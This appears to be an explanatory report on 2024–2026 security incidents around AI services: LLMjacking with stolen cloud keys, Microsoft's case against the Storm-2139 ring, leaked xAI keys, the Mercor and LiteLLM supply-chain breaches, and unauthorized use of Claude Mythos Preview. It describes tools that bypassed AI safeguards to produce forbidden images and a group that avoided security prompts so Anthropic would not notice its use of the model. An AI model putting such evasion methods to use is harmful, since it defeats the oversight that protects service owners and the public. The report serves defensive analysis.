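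Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because publishing a developer's defences in detail would help attackers. RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a developer with very secure data centres would still fall short of SL3 if its vendors were poorly protected. To check the vendors, an assessor would need a list of them, a record of what each can access and evidence of how well each protects it.

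## Stolen access to AI models becomes a trade, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, the same month as RAND's study, the cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for using or reselling access to large language models (LLMs, the kind behind chatbots) through stolen credentials. RAND's study had left this crime out of its scope. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described intruders who broke into a computer running vulnerable web software, took cloud credentials from it and looked for AI models that the account could run. One target was Anthropic's Claude, which Amazon offers through its cloud.

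The thieves' software could test credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Mistral and OpenRouter. At this stage it checked what each credential could do and whether the owner was recording prompts, without putting any real questions to the models. Amazon's standard log records that someone called a model but not what they asked, and customers must turn on a second log to record prompts.

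Brucato's widely quoted figure of over $46,000 a day for the cost to the account's owner is a worst case, not a bill that anyone received. It assumes that a thief runs Claude 2 at its limit of 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) a minute, in four regions, all day, at an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080.

A thief who uses up the limit also locks the owner out of the model.

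Brucato inferred from indirect evidence that the thieves meant to sell access. Some requests carried the label of a reverse proxy, a program that lets many people use a pool of accounts through one address without seeing the keys. Sysdig's follow-up later in 2024, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, reported a tenfold rise in requests during July. Sysdig sells tools that detect such attacks and can count only what it observes, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the trade.

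Most users of the stolen access seem to have wanted cheap access to ordinary models, or access in places where they could not buy it. According to CyberInsider's summary of Sysdig's follow-up, most of the prompts were for role-play, and many attacks came from sanctioned countries such as Russia, where large technology companies restrict access to their models.

### Where thieves find keys

Public code remains the easiest source of keys. Thieves also take keys and sessions from people's computers. When someone logs in to a website, the browser usually receives a session token so the person doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Malware that copies this token lets a thief into the account without a password or any second login check.

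Attackers can also steal many credentials from computers that build software. Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in November 2025, stole credentials through software packages. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analysed data from 6,943 machines hit by the attack and found 33,185 different secrets. About 59% of the machines were automated build and test systems, which often hold keys to many other services.

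The third source is suppliers' databases, such as Hugging Face's store of secrets. These databases are why the 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI and OpenCode mattered to other firms.

Thieves can act on a leak within minutes. Entro, another security vendor, exposed working Amazon keys in an experiment it published in early 2025. It reported that the first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. If a developer notices a mistake the next morning, someone has probably already copied the key.

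### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 describes the resale business in more detail, though only from Microsoft's side. In December 2024 the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* alleges that members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts on several AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

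Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users. The tools bypassed the services' safeguards, and buyers received detailed instructions for producing forbidden content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. A customer whose key had leaked could therefore be charged for the abuse and have its account linked to it.

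The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. After the filings became public in January 2025, some members speculated about who the defendants were, while others posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers and blamed one another. The sender of one email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users and that the sellers might have stolen millions from Azure. Microsoft published the message but did not vouch for the numbers.

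In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft had also identified two people in Florida and Illinois but was withholding their names. The company said it was doing so to protect possible criminal investigations, and that it was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad.

The lawsuit disrupted one seller and revealed the identities of some of its members. Microsoft reported no arrests and no money recovered for customers. Seizing a website also doesn't disable the stolen keys, so anyone else with a copy can keep using them until their owners or Microsoft cancel them.

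### The xAI keys

The keys in the Sysdig and Microsoft cases mostly gave access to models that any paying customer could use. In 2025, two keys to models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned up on GitHub, and the first gave access to models that xAI had not released.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported on 1 May that an xAI employee had published the first key. According to GitGuardian, it gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. The key gave access to the models' interface but not to their weights. Some models had names suggesting that they were unreleased or still in development, and one name included "spacex". GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier told KrebsOnSecurity that some models looked as if xAI had trained them on data from SpaceX and Tesla. But in its own account, GitGuardian wrote that it could only speculate about the training data because it had stopped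 investigating and reported the leak. Neither account describes any misuse of the key, and xAI did not comment.

GitGuardian's scanner found the key on 2 March and automatically emailed the person who had published it. No one acted on this first warning for 59 days, and the key stayed valid. GitGuardian sent hundreds of such emails to developers at about that time and did not follow this one up, although it went to an address at xAI's domain. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys then found the key independently, which shows that others could have found it too.

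On 30 April, after spending several hours looking for a security contact, GitGuardian wrote to xAI itself. Twelve hours later, xAI asked it to resubmit the report through a programme that pays for reports of security flaws. A few hours later, and within a day of GitGuardian's message, the repository disappeared and the key stopped working.

In the second leak, on 13 July, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) published a script containing an xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day that the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest created four days before the leak. The employee had worked for several of Musk's companies, but the article does not explain why he held the key. It also describes the person behind the first leak as a DOGE employee, whereas the site's May report called that person a member of xAI's technical staff. GitGuardian's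 evidence of an xAI email address supports the May report.

The script came down soon after Caturegli warned its author, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article. Deleting a file doesn't affect copies of the key that other people or their scanning programs have already made, and earlier versions of the code may still contain it. Revoking the key makes the service that issued it refuse every copy at once. The owner should therefore revoke the key before cleaning up the code.

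### How common exposed keys are

xAI was far from alone. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) covered a survey that Wiz published that November. Wiz, which sells security tools, examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic. It searched the companies' public code and also looked in places that ordinary scans miss, such as deleted copies of repositories and the personal accounts of employees and contributors.

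In Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the companies had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. The percentage excludes a few of the 50 companies because they had no presence on GitHub, so it represents about 30 firms. It also counts a leaked key to a minor service the same as the most serious case Wiz described. In that case, an unnamed company's Hugging Face token, left in a deleted copy of a repository, gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found employees' keys at that company that exposed the training data for many private models.

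A small public presence offered little protection. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation, while another with 60 repositories had no leak that Wiz could find. Almost half of Wiz's warnings did not reach the company or received no reply. ElevenLabs and LangChain fixed their leaks promptly.

Counts of exposed keys across the internet vary enormously, mainly because they measure different things. Cyble's *When AI Secrets Go Public* (2026) counted places where OpenAI keys appeared, while Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) counted credentials of every kind that still worked. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* is a useful check because Consumer Reports, unlike Cyble, Truffle Security and GitGuardian, is not a security vendor. The newest figure, from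 The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026), covers Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site.

| Source | Where and when | Result | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub code, 2025 | 1,275,105 secrets for AI services | Leaked secrets, whether or not they still worked |
| Consumer Reports | The web, to September 2025 | 103 OpenAI keys, seen 4,700 times | Different keys |
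| Cyble | GitHub and live websites, February 2026 | Over 5,000 repositories and about 3,000 websites | Places, some of which may share a key |
| Truffle Security | 224 million GitHub repositories, July 2026 | 543,699 credentials, including 33,343 Google API keys | Working credentials of all kinds |
| The Hacker News | 7.25 million Gitee repositories, October 2026 | 26,400 credentials | Working credentials for cloud and AI services together |

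The Gitee figure includes keys to Alibaba's cloud as well as to DeepSeek and OpenAI, so the number of AI keys must be smaller. GitGuardian's total, the largest for AI services, was 81% higher than the year before, which implies about 700,000 in 2024. Many of those secrets may have been useless by the time anyone found them. GitGuardian did test one group, 24,008 secrets from settings files for connecting AI models to other software, and only 2,117 were valid. None of these totals shows how many keys led to restricted models.

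Some keys began to give access to AI models after their owners had published them. For years Google told developers to put keys for services such as Maps in the code of their web pages, where visitors could see them. The United Nations University explains that if someone later enabled Google's Gemini models in the same project, the old key could also give access to Gemini, with no notice to the owner. It cites a Truffle Security scan that found 2,863 working Google keys on public web pages.

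AI coding tools have added another way to leak secrets. When a developer lets Anthropic's Claude Code run a command without asking again, the tool saves the whole command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reported that the security company Apiiro had found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files. Claude Code is designed to keep the file out of shared code, but that protection does not carry over when the project is moved to another machine.

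Keys can stay valid for years. Half of the working credentials that Truffle Security found had been public for at least 784 days, and GitGuardian found that over 64% of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. One practical reason, according to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* (2026), is that a key may appear in several programs and settings, and its owner has to update every one or something will break. Short-lived credentials would avoid much of this work by expiring on their own.

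GitHub now blocks many secrets before they reach public code, and Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the leak rate for the types GitHub recognises. But 51.8% of the working credentials were of types GitHub does not block by default, including Google API keys. GitHub also forwards leaked keys to many of the companies that issued them, but does not require those companies to revoke them.

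### Thefts through ordinary business tools

A company can lose a key through its office software even if it never publishes one. The clearest case is the theft of OAuth tokens from Salesloft's chatbot Drift. Google's threat intelligence team dated the thefts to 8–18 August 2025 and said that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The attackers copied the organisations' Salesforce records without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce itself.

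Each victim's losses depended on what its staff and customers had typed into those records. The internet company Cloudflare said the attackers had taken the text of its customer support cases but no attached files. That text could include passwords or keys that customers had pasted in. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and saw no suspicious use of them, but replaced them all. Its services and infrastructure were unaffected.

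On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, which ended access through Drift for every customer at once. This did not cancel the other credentials in the copied records, so each victim had to find and replace them one by one, or ask its customers to do so.

The breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website for its API customers, exposed much less. According to OpenAI's notice of 26 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that an attacker had exported a set of customer data, and gave OpenAI a copy of it on 25 November. The data could include:

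- the name and email address on an API account;
- the user's approximate location, browser and operating system;
- the websites that had referred the user;
- the identification numbers of the user or organisation.

OpenAI said that the attacker had not entered its own systems and that the breach exposed no chats, API requests, usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or government identity documents. It therefore did not advise customers to replace their keys. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted sender to obtain a password or key. A list of OpenAI API account holders, with their email addresses and organisation numbers, would make such messages more convincing.

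## The breach of the training-data contractor Mercor, March 2026

Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts to train AI models, had far more information about AI developers' work than Mixpanel did. In late March 2026, malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source package, reached Mercor's systems, and extortionists later claimed to have 4 terabytes of its data. The reported losses were personal data and inside information rather than model weights.

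### What data contractors do and hold

Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI sell human judgement to AI developers. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor began as a hiring platform and now connects technology companies with specialists who train and test models. Doctors, for example, write clinical cases that are hard enough to make the model fail, and lawyers do the same with legal questions. They then correct the model's answers. According to the Swedish business report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* from Dagens PS, Mercor has more than 100,000 experts in its network, and Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

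This work leaves four kinds of sensitive material on a contractor's systems. One is the developer's project instructions, which tell workers what a good answer looks like. Without them, hundreds of people could not grade answers consistently. A rival who read the instructions would learn which skills the developer wanted to improve and how it judged success.

Evaluation material consists of test questions and their correct answers. If it leaks, another company can train a model on the questions and get a high score without making the model any better. The developer may then have to write a new test.

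Model names appear because someone has to label each project and tell workers which model they are using, even if only by a code name.

The contractor also needs to know who its workers are. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that applicants are interviewed on video by an AI avatar, which analyses their speech as well as their answers. Identity documents and recordings of these interviews could help a thief pose as an approved expert.

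Because the large contractors serve several developers, one break-in can expose the plans of competing companies. Project instructions can also leak without a break-in, as happened in 2025 when an Anthropic contractor left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

The events leading to the breach began with an attack on Trivy, Aqua Security's program for finding security flaws in other software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the attack to 19 March. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* adds that the attackers used a leaked automation token to take over Trivy's release process.

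LiteLLM's maintainers ran Trivy in the automated system that tests their package before release. On 24 March someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The versions were designed to collect credentials from any computer that installed them. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

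The maintainers believed the breach came through Trivy. They suspected that the attackers had then taken over one maintainer's PyPI account and uploaded the files directly. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* instead describes a stolen GitHub account and an attack through the release system. The maintainers were closer to the evidence, but they were still investigating when they wrote.

The sources also differ on the date. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives 27 March, but Datadog gives that date for a later attack on a different package, Telnyx.

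Security researchers, not the maintainers, attributed the attack to a group known as TeamPCP. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported findings from researchers including Datadog and the security company Forcepoint.

Mercor confirmed to Fortune that it was "one of thousands" of companies affected by the attack through LiteLLM. On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had finished its investigation and again named LiteLLM as the source. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts that was filed in Massachusetts, confirmed that the incident had affected their personal information.

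The size of the theft is much less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Record described the claim as hundreds of gigabytes. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and Mercor had not confirmed the amount or the samples' authenticity when Biometric Update published *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

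It is unclear whether the data passed from TeamPCP to Lapsus$, or how. Biometric Update reported that the two groups were believed to have recently begun cooperating. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* describes the attribution as murky and says the evidence points to TeamPCP despite the Lapsus$ name.

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the LiteLLM attack, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The archive contained data linked to 2,488 corporate domains, yet 4 terabytes from Mercor alone would be about 26 times as large. If both figures are roughly right, the malware did not take most of Mercor's data itself. It more likely took credentials, which someone then used to log in and copy the rest.

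Fortune also reported that the intruders might have reached customers' datasets and information about confidential AI projects. Mercor did not comment on this. Reportedly, naming patterns leaked in the breach helped outsiders find Claude Mythos Preview in April.

### Why attackers want a package that routes requests

LiteLLM lets programmers send requests to more than 100 model providers through one interface. Without it, a company that uses OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to write separate code for each. The company supplies a key for each provider, and LiteLLM attaches the right key to each request. Malicious code inside LiteLLM therefore runs where all the keys are handled. NetSPI points out that a compromise there exposes every provider the company uses instead of one.

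LiteLLM's popularity adds to the danger. The security firm Socket puts its downloads at about 23 million a week. Some companies have it without choosing it, because other packages they use, such as tools for building AI agents, install it automatically.

The security company CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build systems were exposed in March. Codekeeper notes that CloudSEK describes these numbers as reconstructed exposure, not as proof that attackers breached any particular organisation. Hudson Rock's list includes Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, but a company's presence on the list doesn't prove that attackers breached it either.

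LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October, which the maintainers explained more fully than the first. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by two LiteLLM staff members, traces the attack to a master key for an internal tool, which LiteLLM had accidentally published on 27 May. Staff soon noticed the mistake, removed the key from the public code and listed it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

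The internal tool held a token with full owner rights to LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. From there the attacker collected more credentials, looking mainly for keys to AI models.

| | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probable way in | Trivy, the security scanner | A published key that still worked |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time available on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
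| Official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy) | Unaffected | Affected for 2 hours 34 minutes |

The Docker image was not compromised in March because it specified the exact version of every component, a simple dependency control. That control did not help in October, when the attacker controlled the release system. After March, LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images so that customers could check where they came from. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own system had built, signed and published the October version, so a valid signature would have falsely reassured customers.

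Help Net Security reported that researchers at Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the theft, to see whether they gave access to the AI models that Amazon hosts. Wiz linked this activity to LLMjacking.

The October investigation is also a reason to treat early accounts of the March attack as provisional. On 21 October LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw, but two days later it identified the uncancelled key instead.

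### What happened to Mercor and its customers

Meta paused its work with Mercor soon after the breach. AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a repost of a WIRED report, cites two sources who said the pause was indefinite. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), a Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal and said the company was investigating.

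Less is publicly known about other developers. WIRED's unnamed sources said that other major laboratories were reconsidering their work with Mercor, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic declined to comment, according to a Journal extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published.

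Workers and applicants sued over the breach. By 4 April The Next Web had reported a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people, and by 23 April the Journal had counted at least seven such suits. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, screenshots of workers' computers and facial biometric data, which people cannot replace as they would a stolen password.

Some of the complaints concern Mercor's ordinary business rather than the breach. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies might own. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" and complied with the law.

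The screenshots could also matter to AI developers. An expert's screen may show a project's instructions and an unreleased model's answers, so monitoring meant to catch cheating would create another copy of both.

One of the cases, *Ananthula v. Mercor.io Corporation*, is in a federal court in northern California. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm seeking affected people, lists claims including negligence and violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs background checks. The plaintiffs want damages and a court order. It appears that no settlement had been made public by December 2026, so the allegations remain untested.

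Mercor offered affected experts credit monitoring, and its business kept growing. Its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June, up from $1 billion in February, the month before the breach. In November, Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, up from about $10 billion in October 2025.

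Investors evidently did not see the breach as a lasting problem, although their confidence is not evidence of whether Meta returned as a customer. Losing a customer as large as Meta, even temporarily, is a real penalty. But if a contractor can suffer a breach like this and double its value within the year, developers probably can't rely on the market to make contractors careful.

### In-house work or tighter terms

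The strongest reason for a developer to bring this work in-house is that contractors share knowledge and systems across customers. Foody writes that Mercor's work for AI laboratories and for other businesses draws on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Sharing may well improve the service, but it is close to the opposite of the compartmentalisation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend.

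Mercor's customers may soon include more direct rivals. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say that Mercor plans an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients. Nothing suggests that Mercor passes one client's secrets to another, but an American laboratory worried about Chinese companies distilling its models would have reason to ask which of its Mercor experts also work for those companies.

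The main argument against moving the work is its scale. Mercor says it pays its experts more than $4 million a day across all its customers, at an average of $111 an hour. That comes to about 36,000 hours of work a day, or 4,500 people working eight hours each. A large developer could hire a few thousand people, but it would struggle to employ every kind of doctor, lawyer and scientist for the few hours a month it needs each of them. Many would not leave their profession for the job, and Foody says demand from AI laboratories is already three to four times what Mercor can supply.

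A developer that did this work in-house would still have the weaknesses that caused this breach. Its own engineers can install a malicious version of LiteLLM, and an xAI employee published the first of that company's leaked keys. The developer would also have to store the experts' identity documents itself.

It seems better for the contractor to recruit, vet and pay the experts, and for the experts to work on the developer's systems and leave the files there. The contractor would see only code names that reveal nothing about a model or where it runs. Developers could reserve the most revealing tasks, such as writing the final tests for an unreleased model, for employees. Someone who broke into the contractor's systems would then learn who the experts were but little about the models.

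This arrangement has drawbacks. The developer has to build and monitor a secure workplace for thousands of temporary users, each with an account that someone could steal. The contractor finds it harder to check the quality of the work and loses the lessons that Foody hopes to carry from one customer to the next, so it may ask for more money or refuse the arrangement.

It would also do little for the experts, because Mercor would still hold their documents and recordings. They would benefit more if Mercor deleted interview recordings soon after each hiring decision. Mercor would probably lose little by doing so, unless the plaintiffs are right that it uses the recordings to train AI models.

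## Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, two weeks after the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared, a small online group began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to offer to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the case on 21 April. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that details from the Mercor breach had helped the group find the model. Nearly everything known about how the group got in comes from this one person.

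### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model can surpass all but the most skilled people at this. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

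Attackers could use the same skill to break into systems, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch on 7 April, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants could reach the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they didn't need a copy of the weights to scan their software.

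More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched on 7 April, according to a letter from 35 members of the US House of Representatives (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). This made a head start valuable, since anyone who could use Mythos in the following weeks could in principle have looked for the same flaws.

Outsiders could check only part of what Anthropic claimed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that Anthropic reported 89% agreement between security contractors and the model on how severe its findings were, but not how often the model raised false alarms. If false alarms were common, an amateur would struggle to tell real flaws from false ones. Mozilla did provide some evidence from outside the company, saying it had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's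 AI model Mythos*, 2026).

### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to look for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reproduces long extracts from Bloomberg's article, reports that members used bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that AI companies had left publicly accessible.

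Bloomberg's source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for a company that Bloomberg chose not to name. The work gave the source permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The group then made "an educated guess" about where Mythos was online, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said that the Mercor breach had revealed this format.

By this account, the guess worked on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and the group was still using the model two weeks later. The source said members wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. They had avoided cybersecurity prompts and tried tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice the group. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

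Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* reports that Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of how the group gained access, and no evidence of what members did with the model at other times. The source feared reprisals and had an obvious interest in making the group look harmless.

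Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through one of its vendor environments. It did not confirm that the access had happened, although many headlines suggested it had confirmed more. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the company had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems, though the investigation was still at an early stage.

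Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who linked the activity to an external development platform rather than the API Anthropic's customers use. It adds that Anthropic had not said when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data.

### Whose access the group used

Reports conflict on whether the group relied on the contractor's own valid access or on accounts and keys that several people shared. The extracts on Slashdot support the first explanation. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* and SiliconANGLE both refer to the member's "credentials", which is also consistent with the first explanation.

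Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) instead reports that unauthorised users exploited the shared accounts and API keys of penetration-testing vendors, which companies hire to simulate attacks on them. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), also lists "shared credentials" among the causes. Hackread appears to attribute its version to Bloomberg, but neither Slashdot's long extracts from Bloomberg's report nor SiliconANGLE's summary of it mentions shared accounts or keys. The contractor's own access therefore seems the more likely explanation.

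Both versions could be partly true. One person's permission does not explain how a handful of people used the model. The others may have logged in as the contractor, or the contractor may have typed prompts for them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says only that the worker gave colleagues access to the model.

Whether the contractor used a personal or a shared account would affect what Anthropic and its vendor should fix. If the contractor used a valid personal account, changing the password would not have helped, because the contractor would have received the new one. The problem would have been that the account had too much access. If several workers shared an account, the vendor would also have had trouble identifying who was responsible, and closing the account would have locked out its legitimate users.

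### What earlier leaks contributed

Bloomberg's source is the only basis for the link to Mercor, and Anthropic's statement did not mention Mercor. The link is plausible, since contractors like Mercor have access to model names and the timing fits. But the group may not have needed Mercor's data, because someone who evaluates Anthropic's models for a living would probably have seen how the company names them.

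Weeks earlier, on 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public through the system it uses to manage its website. The files included images, PDFs, details of an exclusive event for chief executives and a draft blog post about Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet announced. Anthropic ended public access to the files after Fortune told it of the problem, and blamed "human error" in the system's configuration (Fortune, 2026).

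Five days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that staff had bundled a debugging file into a routine update. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code. Within hours people had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic said the leak was a packaging mistake and had exposed no customer data or credentials.

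Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House, wrote a letter in response to the leak. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported on 2 April that he had asked how susceptible Anthropic was to further outside attacks, and noted that source material from Claude Code had leaked once before. The group began using Mythos on 7 April.

Nobody has shown that the March exposures contributed to the April case. The website files made the model's name public 12 days before the launch, and a group that hunted for unreleased models very likely saw the news. The name is useful to someone who already knows the pattern it fits. But Anthropic announced the name on 7 April, so the group could have made the same guess that day without the leak.

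The evidence that the Claude Code leak helped the group find Mythos is even weaker. Copies of the code were on GitHub, where the group's bots searched, but there is no published report that the group found anything useful in them. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions the exposed files as an earlier security lapse, not as a cause of the later one. The two March leaks are better evidence of careless mistakes at Anthropic at the time than of how the group found Mythos.

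### Why a secret address is a poor lock

If Bloomberg's account is right, several things had to go wrong, and a different control could have interrupted each of them.

| Step | Evidence | Control that could have stopped it | Where the control falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group learned how Anthropic names its models | Bloomberg's source | Give contractors code names that reveal nothing | Other leaks, or a contractor's memory, may reveal the pattern |
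| The group entered the vendor environment | Bloomberg's source; Anthropic confirms only where the alleged access took place | Personal, short-lived accounts with a second login check | A contractor with a current account still gets in |
| The environment let the group use Mythos | Bloomberg saw a demonstration | Check each person's permission for each model | No help if the contractor was meant to have Mythos |
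| Several people used the model | Bloomberg's source | Accept logins only from devices the vendor issued | The contractor can still type in prompts for friends |
| Use continued for two weeks | Bloomberg's source | Alert staff when an account uses a model outside its assignment | Someone must keep the assignments up to date |

The permission check would probably have done the most to prevent the unauthorized use. A model's address only specifies where to send requests, and using the right address proves nothing about the sender. Every legitimate user needs the address, so it ends up in programs, settings files, logs and instructions, and any copy can leak. The company also cannot withdraw the address from one person without changing it for everyone.

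Addresses that follow a pattern are also easy to guess. If a known pattern leaves 1,000 plausible names for a new model, a program that tries one a second will get through them all in under 17 minutes. A key of 128 random bits, by contrast, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a program making a billion guesses a second would need some 10^22 years to try them all. Anthropic could have prevented the guess by making the address random too, but a contractor could still have read it in a colleague's instructions.

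A permission check on each model makes the server refuse any account not approved for that model. With this check, the server would have refused the group even if they had guessed correctly. Ideally, the server gives the same refusal for a model that doesn't exist, so outsiders can't use the response to confirm a model's name.

The blogger Kyars (2026) infers that the contractor's access to the vendor environment also worked for a model the contractor was not supposed to use. This is the simplest explanation of Bloomberg's account, though Anthropic has not confirmed it. One possible reason is that permission to evaluate Anthropic's models covered every model in the environment, including new ones as they arrived. That would fit the group's claim to have used other unreleased models.

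Alternatively, the vendor environment may have sent all its workers' requests to Anthropic under one shared key. Anthropic could then have confirmed that a request for Mythos came from an approved vendor, but not which worker made it. The check therefore has to apply to the individual worker, either inside the vendor environment or at Anthropic with the worker's identity attached. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) similarly describes the group as exploiting the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor.

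The vendor may have assigned the contractor to evaluate Mythos. In that case, the contractor's own use was legitimate and only the friends' use was not, which no permission check could have prevented. The need to guess the model's location makes this less likely, since a contractor with that assignment would presumably have received the address.

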